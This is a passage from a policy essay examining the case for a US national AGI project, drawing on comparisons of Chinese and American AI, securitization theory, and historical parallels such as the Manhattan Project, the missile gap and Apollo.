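| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

Public tests may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, intentionally or not.

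Hacking is probably the most relevant of these abilities to a military contest. The best open model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

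A single figure for China's lag behind the US in AI can mislead. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the lag had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put it at three to five months. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

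The claim that Chinese companies are close behind still holds on nearly all of these measures. A lead of three to seven months leaves little time to field new weapons, which is a problem for people who expect a decisive advantage.

### What does China's military want from AI?

China's government is open about wanting AI for its armed forces. Its 2019 defense white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". At the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The US Department of Defense's annual reports on China describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI and large amounts of data would help Chinese commanders find weak points in US forces and strike them.

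China's military is also buying AI. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes won the most work, but private companies and universities won some too, so China's commercial AI should not be treated as separate from its military.

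A military that buys AI may still struggle to use it well. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) found Chinese defense experts worrying in their own journals about poor data, inadequate testing, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust the systems. Many American officers have the same worries about their own forces.

This evidence justifies concern about how China would fight a war, but it has little to do with AGI, because a drone can recognize a tank without matching people at every cognitive task. The US-China commission found in November 2026 that China's military was still seeking Nvidia's best chips. That finding is ambiguous, because the same chips can run a targeting system or help train a general model.

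### Is there a state project to reach AGI first?

China's state plan for AI, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017, set a goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan covers research, industry and defense, but China could meet that goal without building AGI.

The clearest official reference to AGI came in April 2023, when the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. A month later, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote the same technology, but officials announced no crash program.

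Later statements put more weight on using AI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi acknowledged that China had gaps to close and called for self-reliance in chips and software, with a strong focus on applications. That August, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The plan gave no date for AGI. This fits the strategy that the US-China commission's working group described in March 2026.

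Specialists disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), Hannas, Chang and colleagues argue that China is pursuing another route to AGI. Wuhan is putting AI into industry, commerce and public administration, where it can learn from the physical world. On this view, Americans who look only for giant language models could miss what China is doing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to AGI, and that the American belief in a race could help to start one.

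The disagreement is partly about what counts as a race. Hannas and his colleagues have good evidence that Chinese institutions take AGI seriously and that the state supports some of their work. This isn't evidence that China's leaders expect AGI to settle the contest with America, or that they are committing national resources to building it first. Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder has said so, but so have the heads of several American companies that aren't part of a state project.

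If the Chinese state were racing to build AGI, it would probably be concentrating its computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimated how much electricity the buildings could use from the number and type of cooling units, and which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales. The site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), which is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

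Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Three sites of that size would have about a fifth of the computing power of Colossus 2. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A shortage of chips doesn't prove a lack of ambition, and Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent computing power abroad.

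Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips so that its own industry becomes self-reliant. A government that expected the AGI race to end within a couple of years would probably take every good chip it could get. Beijing's policy makes more sense if it expects a long contest, or fears depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

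The evidence so far supports the claims about China's models and military much better than the claim that its government is racing to build AGI. An American project that started now would be responding to a race that nobody has shown to exist, although a secret Chinese project is possible and China's leaders could change their minds as AI improves.

### Two threats that were smaller than they looked

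In 1939, American scientists had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Albert Einstein mentioned the mines in his August 2 letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible.

By the summer of 1942, when the US Army was taking over the American atomic bomb project, German officials had decided against a crash program because they didn't expect a bomb in time to affect the war. By a common estimate, Germany spent about a thousandth of the $2 billion that the United States spent. Its physicists never produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago on December 2, 1942.

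The Allies learned that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one only in November 1944, when scientists on an American intelligence mission called Alsos read captured papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory the following month because his reason for being there was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place on July 16, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9.

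By then, the project had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to blame the project's lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. She suggests that with accurate assessments, the project might have been less willing to accept a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. Those assessments can't fully explain the lack of caution, because Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test. The project continued after the original threat was gone, which is a reason to doubt that an AGI project would slow down if China turned out not to be racing.

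The belief in a "missile gap" rested on an overestimate of Soviet missile numbers. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after new spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still more than the actual number of about four.

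The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The false estimate made such a large force easier to justify, though it wasn't the only cause, since the Eisenhower administration had already begun the Minuteman program and the Air Force wanted even more missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

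The agencies' 1958 figures were estimates of what Soviet industry could produce, but many people in Washington took them as estimates of what it was producing. People make a similar mistake when they treat a small gap between Chinese and American AI models as evidence that China's government is racing to build AGI.

### The case for not waiting

Hawks can reply that intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. In July 1949, American agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely get its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. It tested one the next month. Proof that China was ahead might also come too late to act on, especially if AI soon starts building its own successors without human help. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many hawks on technology policy believe the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power, and that delay in tightening controls could give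 China the lead.

The argument for racing as a precaution is serious, and it doesn't require much confidence that China is racing. If losing a real race would be a hundred times as bad as racing unnecessarily, a planner should race whenever the chance that China is racing is above about 1%. But that ratio assumes an unnecessary race would be fairly harmless. If such a race could provoke a war or lead people to build an AGI they can't control, the two mistakes might be about equally bad, and the threshold would be closer to 50%.

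The United States could also take precautions short of a crash program. The hawks Rhodium Group describes mainly want tighter controls on chips. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American advantage over China in computing power in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. Anthropic's version of the argument includes limits on the speed of American development, which would be workable only if China slowed down too. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several analysts responded to the alarm over DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 by arguing for restricting China's progress rather than speeding up America's.

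Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any centralized US project should have a body to track foreign progress toward AGI. Its analysts would use grid data to monitor how much energy Chinese data centers consume, study chip smuggling and the effects of export controls, and keep lists of China's most important AI organizations and researchers. They would also write detailed plans for crises, including what to do if strong evidence emerged that China had achieved AGI or was about to. She wants the body kept strictly apart from the teams building AGI, because they would have a reason to exaggerate China's progress so that they could go faster.

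She suggests it could be an office in the Department of Defense. This would separate the analysts from the builders, but perhaps not from people who would benefit from a higher estimate of the threat. During the missile gap debate, the Air Force, which was asking for more missiles, made higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did.

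## What does securitization theory say about calling AGI a matter of national survival?

The Air Force's high estimates of the Soviet missile force mattered because people who controlled the budget believed them. Securitization theory, from the field of international relations, is about how such a claim wins acceptance and what a government can do once it has. Its main text is *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Scholars at the time disagreed about whether security meant only war and armies or also covered the economy and the environment. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde answered that security is a particular kind of politics that people can apply to almost any subject.

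Securitization starts when a speaker, usually someone in authority, says that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. This "referent object" can be a state, a culture or a species. The speaker argues that ordinary procedures would be too slow or too weak to save it. If the audience agrees, the government can take exceptional measures that people would not otherwise tolerate, such as secrecy, emergency spending or limits on rights.

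E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares calling something a security threat to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. But a speaker who declares a mortal threat makes what the theory calls a "securitizing move", and the issue is securitized only when the audience accepts the claim.

Desecuritization is the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining, budgets and courts. During the détente of the 1970s, for example, governments on both sides of the Cold War came to treat more of their dealings as open to negotiation. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred desecuritization because, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, security language puts the state at the center and can lead to escalating responses outside the limits of law. It can also contribute to a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look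 to others like preparations for attack, so they take precautions too and everyone ends up less safe.

A central problem in securitization theory is that, if declaring a threat works like making a promise, it is unclear why anyone else has to agree. Stritzel (2007) found internal tensions of this sort in the theory and thought its account was often too vague.

Thierry Balzacq's *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) treats securitization as persuasion. A speaker has to fit the claim to the audience's fears and to what is happening at the time. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the US-China commissioners' warnings became easier to believe, although the commissioners had not changed them. Balzacq also distinguishes moral support, which may come from the public, from formal support, which comes from a body that can authorize the measures.

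In *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, Floyd dropped the requirements that an audience approve and that the threat be existential. On this view, securitization succeeds when somebody acts and justifies the action by citing the threat the speaker declared.

### The 2024 recommendation, part by part

The US-China commission's call for a Manhattan Project-like program to reach AGI fits some parts of the theory better than others.

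| Part of the theory | In the 2024 recommendation | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A commission that Congress created to advise it | Well |
| Thing to protect | US leadership and the balance of power | Well |
| Mortal threat | A "perpetual strategic disadvantage", in one commissioner's words | Partly, since a country can survive a disadvantage |
| Audience | Congress, which would have to create and fund the program | Well |
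| Exceptional measures | A wartime-style program with first claim on suppliers | Partly, since the DX rating already exists in law |
| Acceptance | No program by early December 2026 | Not at all |

The commissioners made a weaker claim about the threat, in less dramatic language, than Leopold Aschenbrenner had five months earlier. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake", which is almost a textbook securitizing move. But Aschenbrenner was a private citizen writing for the public, while the commissioners had an official audience.

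The recommendation was only an attempt at securitization, because Congress did not enact it. The commissioners didn't get the formal support that Balzacq thought necessary. The recommendation also fails Floyd's test, because no program followed.

OpenAI's Sam Altman privately made a similar argument to US intelligence officers in 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. He warned them of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded it was just a sales pitch.

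The broader claim that Chinese AI threatens the United States has been much more successful. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Transformer reports that it did so partly out of concern about AGI. Trump's officials kept talking about a race but disagreed about what winning it would mean. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning meant the world running on American technology. Officials can therefore accept that there is a race and still see no need for a national AGI project.

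Companies have also used the race to ask the government to do less. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same pattern in testimony and company statements. This is unusual for the theory, which mostly deals with governments taking more power. It also suggests that some of the most vocal speakers would resist a national project, since a company that invokes China to escape regulation is unlikely to want the state to take over its lab.

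### What studies of AI and security have found

Chinese officials also make securitizing moves. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, studied official Chinese discourse and found that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind technologically, and the party's concern for its own survival, made the argument persuasive. Zeng warned that securitizing AI could backfire by pushing China toward an inward-looking techno-nationalism that would hurt its AI industry.

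*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the success of ChatGPT, an American product, made people in China worry about losing ground to the United States and about the party's control over ideas. The Chinese government responded to these security concerns by regulating generative AI, whereas companies in the United States used a security argument to call for fewer rules.

Chinese views of military AI look less aggressive than the American debate might suggest. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) found considerable admiration for American leadership and more interest in catching up with the United States than in overtaking it.

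Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, collected official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, and mapped which terms appeared within about 15 words of each other. In the American texts, "risk" was the best-connected term, and the terms most closely tied to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the best-connected term was *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and the term most closely tied to it was "stability".

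The American texts therefore described AI mainly as something to test and manage, which is the language of ordinary politics. But this finding depends heavily on the choice of texts. Guo and Zhang were studying regulation, and their sample included President Biden's since-revoked executive order on AI. A similar map of defense budgets or congressional testimony on China might look very different.

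### Can talk of a race start one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) is the earliest of the main papers on race rhetoric. It is a five-page argument with no survey or experiment. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of running one. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

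Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which compares how people in the West and in China talk about AI. According to the summary in MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*, Western speakers are the main promoters of the story of a US-China race to AGI, while Chinese public statements emphasize economic modernization and rules to prevent an arms race in military AI. The story risks becoming true because it gives people a reason to neglect safety and adopt military AI faster. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

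Public statements are weak evidence of what a government is doing in secret, since a state that was racing might well talk about cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also claims that American rhetoric could draw China into a race. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. Zeng's work also shows that Beijing had domestic reasons to treat AI as a security matter by 2021, before the American proposals for an AGI project appeared.

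Even the word "race" is doubtful. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition is not an arms race, because AI is a technology with many uses rather than a particular weapon, though they accept that it could include one in military applications. A Lawfare article objects that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge about AI spreads quickly to whoever is behind. People who expect a decisive advantage would answer that superintelligence is the finish line, but then calling the competition a race assumes what they need to prove.

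Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) is harsher about motives. He compares warnings about AGI to warnings about cyberwar, which exaggerated the threat of catastrophic attacks and drew attention away from everyday espionage. In his view, defense contractors and the offices that buy from them gain from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory. Lindsay also put the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, which is hard to defend now that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on that forecast.

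### What a successful claim would permit

If a president or Congress accepted that national survival depended on AGI, securitization theory suggests that the resulting program would probably be secret, because the rival could learn anything the public learned. It would also move fast, since each review would seem to help the rival. Public debate would shrink, partly because critics would lack the information to challenge officials. Security agencies would have a strong claim to run the project because they already keep secrets and deal with enemies.

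*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) contrasts commercial AGI, which is accountable to customers and regulators, with a state-grade version that is accountable to a national command and tolerates more risk in critical uses. This is a proposed classification, and it can't yet be checked against a real state system because nobody has built one. A 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues, as described in MINT Research's review, argues that democratic limits on government have historically been fragile wherever officials invoke security.

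The Manhattan Project had all four features. The Army ran it, and most members of Congress voted for its money without knowing what it was for. Harry Truman, who as a senator led an investigation of war spending, learned the details only after he became president. The audience can also be tiny, as it was when Einstein addressed his 1939 warning to President Roosevelt. An AGI project could likewise begin after a few people accepted the claim in a classified briefing that outsiders couldn't observe.

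A contest with a rival doesn't always produce a secret military program. The United States raced the Soviet Union to the moon through NASA, a civilian agency, and showed the landing on live television. One reason may be that the moon race was largely about prestige, and an unseen victory brings little prestige. A government that thought it was racing for survival would have less reason to publicize its work. Securitization theory identifies what an accepted threat permits officials to do, but they still choose how much of that permission to use.

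### Some threats are real

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde accepted that countries sometimes face mortal dangers and that a government that insisted on ordinary procedure could lose a war. They thought securitization could be unavoidable against an implacable aggressor, but they wanted leaders to treat it as a choice with drawbacks and to justify it. Their theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat, whether the danger is real or, like the missile gap, mostly imaginary. Showing that someone made a securitizing move therefore doesn't refute their claim about the danger. Finding out whether China is racing to build AGI requires evidence about chips, budgets and data centers.

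Floyd has since extended the theory by asking when securitization is morally justified. Her conditions, which resemble those for a just war, include a real threat, something worth protecting and a response that suits the danger. A national AGI project would have trouble meeting the first condition as long as the evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI is so weak. It might also fail the last, because tighter chip controls could address much of the danger with less risk of provoking a war.

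The same tests apply to people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Dario Amodei, signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The referent object in that statement was humanity. Some speakers have asked for drastic measures to protect it. Lindsay quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large new training runs, which governments could enforce only with unusual powers over data centers. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of extinction already draws attention and regulation away from present harms, such as automated weapons and algorithmic surveillance.

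A warning about extinction can support the same project as a warning about China, even though the first seems to be a reason to stop and the second a reason to hurry. Someone who believes that AGI could kill everyone may conclude that only the state should be allowed to build it. Aschenbrenner feared both rogue superintelligence and a Chinese victory, and he wanted one government project to deal with both.

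## Would weapons and intelligence tools be the project's default deliverables?

One prediction is that if a national AGI project's purpose were military superiority, weapons and intelligence tools would be its default deliverables. Officials would deploy them before any civilian product, without having to make a special case for each one. An official who wanted to use the same computers for cancer research would have to explain how the research helped against China or ask Congress for an exception.

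The prediction allows for civilian products as well as weapons. Nuclear technology in the United States had civilian uses, but they came after the military ones. In August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, a Manhattan Project reactor in Tennessee began supplying radioactive isotopes for medicine and research, and the first shipment went to a cancer hospital in St. Louis. A reactor first propelled an American submarine in January 1955, nearly three years before the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station opened.

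The prediction that weapons and intelligence tools would be the project's default deliverables would be wrong if the AGI's first users outside its laboratory were mostly doctors and teachers, or if every military use needed separate approval. Nobody can check this prediction against a real AGI project, so the case for it rests on how public programs usually work.

### Why military products would need no special case

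People judge a program by what its founders promised. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) reviewed research on agencies with several goals and concluded that they tend to neglect a secondary goal when it interferes with the main one and outsiders can't easily measure it. His main case is the US Forest Service, which has to supply timber, protect wildlife and provide recreation. Some observers accuse it of putting timber first, and timber output is easier to measure than the health of a forest.

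Civilian uses of an AGI would slow work on the main goal, a military lead, whenever computing power was short, since a chip running a tutor can't also search for flaws in Chinese software. Some civilian results, such as new drugs, would be easier to measure than that lead, which is very hard to judge when the rival is secretive. Managers might therefore try to improve whatever measure of the lead they had. If that was a benchmark score, they would build a better general model rather than a weapon.

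*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* studied agencies whose staff must both support and restrain the same people or companies. These agencies are less likely to achieve their goals, partly because staff are unsure how their work fits the agency's priorities. Ranking the goals is a standard remedy, but it can lead staff to neglect the lowest-ranked ones. A project told to beat China and serve the public would probably rank beating China first.

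Projects with the same name can have different deliverables if their purposes differ. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* suggested five functions, including getting the leading AI companies to develop shared safety protocols and building highly secure government data centers. This is only a plan, so it shows how purpose affects what people propose, but not what a program ends up making.

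The department that pays for a project decides what counts as finished work. A federal law dating from 1809 requires agencies to spend money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it. If the Department of Defense paid for an AGI, its officials would write the requirements in the contract, and they would normally start from a problem the armed forces have. Congress can make exceptions, but these need a justification that weapons in a defense budget do not. In the budget for fiscal 1993, Congress gave the department $210 million for breast cancer research after patients and their supporters campaigned for more funding. The Department of Energy would have more freedom, because it already pays for civilian science as well as nuclear weapons.

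Secrecy would limit who could use the AGI first. About 4.2 million people were eligible for US security clearances in October 2019, a little over 1% of the population, and most of them worked for the armed forces, the government or its contractors. Developers improve a product using feedback from its users, so a classified AGI would get better at the work that people with clearances do.

This restriction can last for decades. From 1960 to 1972, intelligence analysts used photographs from the Corona spy satellites to count Soviet missiles. President Clinton released the pictures in 1995, and archaeologists have since used them to find ancient roads and settlements. However, a project could keep a model's weights secret and still let the public use the model, as companies do with chatbots. Secrecy would favor military users only if officials also wanted to hide what the model could do.

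Yearly budgets also mean that the leaders of a long program have to defend it well before it has achieved its goal, and military value makes that easier. On September 18, 1963, President Kennedy complained to James Webb, NASA's administrator, that space had "lost a lot of its glamour". Webb warned that a proposed budget cut would delay the moon landing, which was still years away, by at least a year. In the recording of their meeting, which the JFK Library (2011) released, Kennedy said they needed to find "a military use for what we're doing and spending in space". He thought the program would otherwise look like a stunt, and that they could justify it much better on national security grounds than on prestige.

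Kennedy was speaking privately about a civilian program he had championed, so his comments are good evidence that the pressure exists. They are weaker evidence that the pressure changes what a program makes, because Apollo still went to the moon. The multiyear contracts the US-China commission wanted would also have spared an AGI project some of these yearly fights.

An AGI project would probably also be short of computing power. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wants the project to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips used to train most AI models). Whoever allocated those chips would have to decide which uses came first.

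### Dividing 100 units of computing power

An invented example shows how much the choice of goal matters. A project has 100 units of computing power and five possible uses for them. Its managers give each use a score from 1 to 10 for how much it would widen the lead over a rival, and another for how much it would benefit the public. They then divide the computing power in proportion to one set of scores:

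units for a use = 100 × its score ÷ the total of all the scores

This rule assumes diminishing returns. It gives the best result if the value of each use is its score multiplied by the logarithm of its units, so that each doubling of the units adds the same value. Without diminishing returns, the managers would do best to give all 100 units to the use with the highest score.

| Use | Score for lead | Units if lead is the goal | Score for public benefit | Units if public benefit is the goal |
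|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 8 | 40 | 1 | 5 |
| Intelligence analysis | 6 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Missile defense | 4 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Drug discovery | 1 | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Tutoring | 1 | 5 | 6 | 30 |

Cyber operations, intelligence analysis and missile defense get 90 units if the managers want a lead, and 25 if they want to benefit the public. Managers with no special fondness for weapons would still reach the higher figure by doing what the project's founders asked.

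Suppose they give the lead a weight of w and public benefit a weight of 1 − w. The three security uses then get 25 + 65w units, which is more than half once w is above about 0.38. With these scores, the project could spend most of its computing power on security even if public benefit had somewhat more weight than the lead. Other scores would give a different threshold.

### The case for expecting something else

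The project's first product would be a general model, and its first user would probably be the project itself. Barnett and Scher expect that a US project would by default automate the development of AI, and then of other technologies that could give it a decisive advantage. Suppose the managers in the example add AI research to the list and give it a score of 20 for the lead, more than any other use could get, because it would speed up everything else. AI research then takes 50 units, the three security uses fall from 90 units to 45, and drug discovery and tutoring get 5 between them.

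This is a good reason to limit the prediction to products that people use outside the laboratory. But there is still no reason to expect civilian products any sooner, because security gets nine-tenths of what remains after AI research.

Concern for safety could make the project more military. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, but they suggest that aiming for a specific strategic capability might be much safer than building superintelligence and looking for an advantage afterward. The AI could then stay less capable, and so be less likely to escape control. A project that took this advice might choose a weapon at the start. It might instead choose something peaceful, since Barnett and Scher ask whether strong defenses or a credible promise to share AI's benefits could achieve the same end.

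Another objection is that countries need wealth as well as weapons to stay ahead. Barnett and Scher ask whether AI systems that replace human workers could give the United States a large economic advantage, and whether the country could turn that advantage into lasting control without making AI any more capable. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that leading in military AI is necessary but not enough. Martell was the Department of Defense's chief digital and AI officer, so he is unlikely to overlook its needs. The AGI program he and Chessen propose would work on personalized education, health care, government services and cyber defense.

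If the managers in the example accepted this argument, they might raise drug discovery's score for the lead from 1 to 4 and tutoring's from 1 to 3. The security uses would then get 72 units instead of 90. How far they should raise the scores depends on how long they expect the contest to last. A better tutor strengthens the economy years later, when the students are at work, so it has a lot of value in a 30-year contest but almost none to someone who thinks superintelligence will settle everything within months.

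Superiority can also be defined too broadly. Webb told Kennedy in 1963 that the space program would increase national power through the whole economy. By that standard, nearly any useful product helps against a rival, so we can infer very little from a military-superiority rationale about what a project would make.

Some security products aren't weapons either. Software that finds and repairs flaws in a hospital's computers protects patients, and Aschenbrenner wants his project to start with defenses. If missile defense and half of the cyber operations in the example count as defensive, a project aimed at gaining a lead spends 50 units on offensive hacking and intelligence rather than 90. But an AI can use the same skill to find a flaw whether its user means to repair it or exploit it. The objection is a good reason not to call everything the project makes a weapon, but it gives less support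 to the idea that hospitals would get the tools before the armed forces.

The contractors would also be companies with civilian customers of their own. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that the government ran the Manhattan Project, whereas the main people, ideas and investments in AI are in the private sector, where companies compete for market share. Similarly, the historian Adam Tooze argued in an October 2026 column for Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, that AI is unprecedented as a geopolitical threat because it came from the commercial world of search engines and advertising. People can also compare a program to the Manhattan Project without wanting weapons from it. The White House makes that comparison for the Genesis Mission, whose supporters promise fusion energy and treatments for disease, according to CAFE's *Is America Really at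 War Over AI*.

Civilian markets could make the state project more military. If companies already sell AI tutors and drug-discovery tools, the government has little reason to pay for more of them and can spend its money on things only a government would buy, such as weapons. That would do the public little harm as long as the companies kept their own chips and staff. But if the project took over all the leading labs, as some proposals imply, civilian products would have to compete with military ones for the same computing power.

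### What the nuclear comparison misses

Rebecca Gibbons argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misdirecting policy. The comparison has become common in Washington. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), she says that analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project itself.

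An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the weapons could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour. The head of an AI company can also decide alone to release a model, but the harm comes later, when other people use it to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that publicly releasing a general tool that people can keep improving has no nuclear equivalent. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show most Americans are uncomfortable leaving that decision to one person.

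Her point about release weakens the prediction that an AGI project would make weapons by default. The engineers at Los Alamos knew they were making a bomb, but people can decide what a general model is for after it exists. A secret state project, however, wouldn't release its model. Officials would keep it under a single chain of command, much as they keep the nuclear arsenal, so the comparison with nuclear weapons would fit the project better than it fits today's AI companies. Gibbons wants the US government to have the time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which a project founded on winning a race would have trouble providing.

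### Why did Apollo produce a moon landing?

Apollo is the main counterexample, because the United States started it to beat a military rival and got a moon landing rather than a weapon. Kennedy set the goal in spring 1961, soon after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* describes a November 1962 White House meeting at which Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system" and that he was otherwise "not that interested in space".

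Apollo also had many of the features that people want for an AGI project. Chessen and Martell estimate that it cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, about the same as the Manhattan Project. In a memorandum of April 11, 1962, Kennedy gave it the highest national priority, the DX rating, which gave it first claim on suppliers (the memorandum is listed in the JFK Library's *James E. Webb’s Career*). The US-China commission later wanted the same rating for AI. A Cold War motive, a large budget and first claim on suppliers are therefore not enough to make a program produce weapons.

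Part of the explanation is the kind of victory American leaders wanted. In a report that NASA has published, space policy advisers treated ballistic missiles as a separate need and put national prestige first among their reasons for a space program. In May 1961, the chairman of the House space committee told Vice President Johnson that a strong civilian program was the best way to show American leadership in space (Brooks, 1961, *Recommendations re the National Space Program*).

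In the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*, Congress also left weapons and military operations to the Department of Defense. It declared that American space programs should serve "peaceful purposes for the benefit of all mankind" and put NASA, a civilian agency, in charge of the rest of them. The armed forces and intelligence agencies had their own missiles and spy satellites, so they didn't need Apollo to supply any. Biber lists this kind of separation among the remedies for agencies with conflicting goals, though he warns that it often isn't feasible.

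Civilian control without a civilian goal would not have kept weapons from being the default deliverables. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put atomic energy under a civilian commission but made public welfare subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The US arsenal grew from 13 warheads in 1947 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The Cold War would probably have produced a large arsenal whatever the act said, but under the act nobody at the commission had to argue that making warheads was its job.

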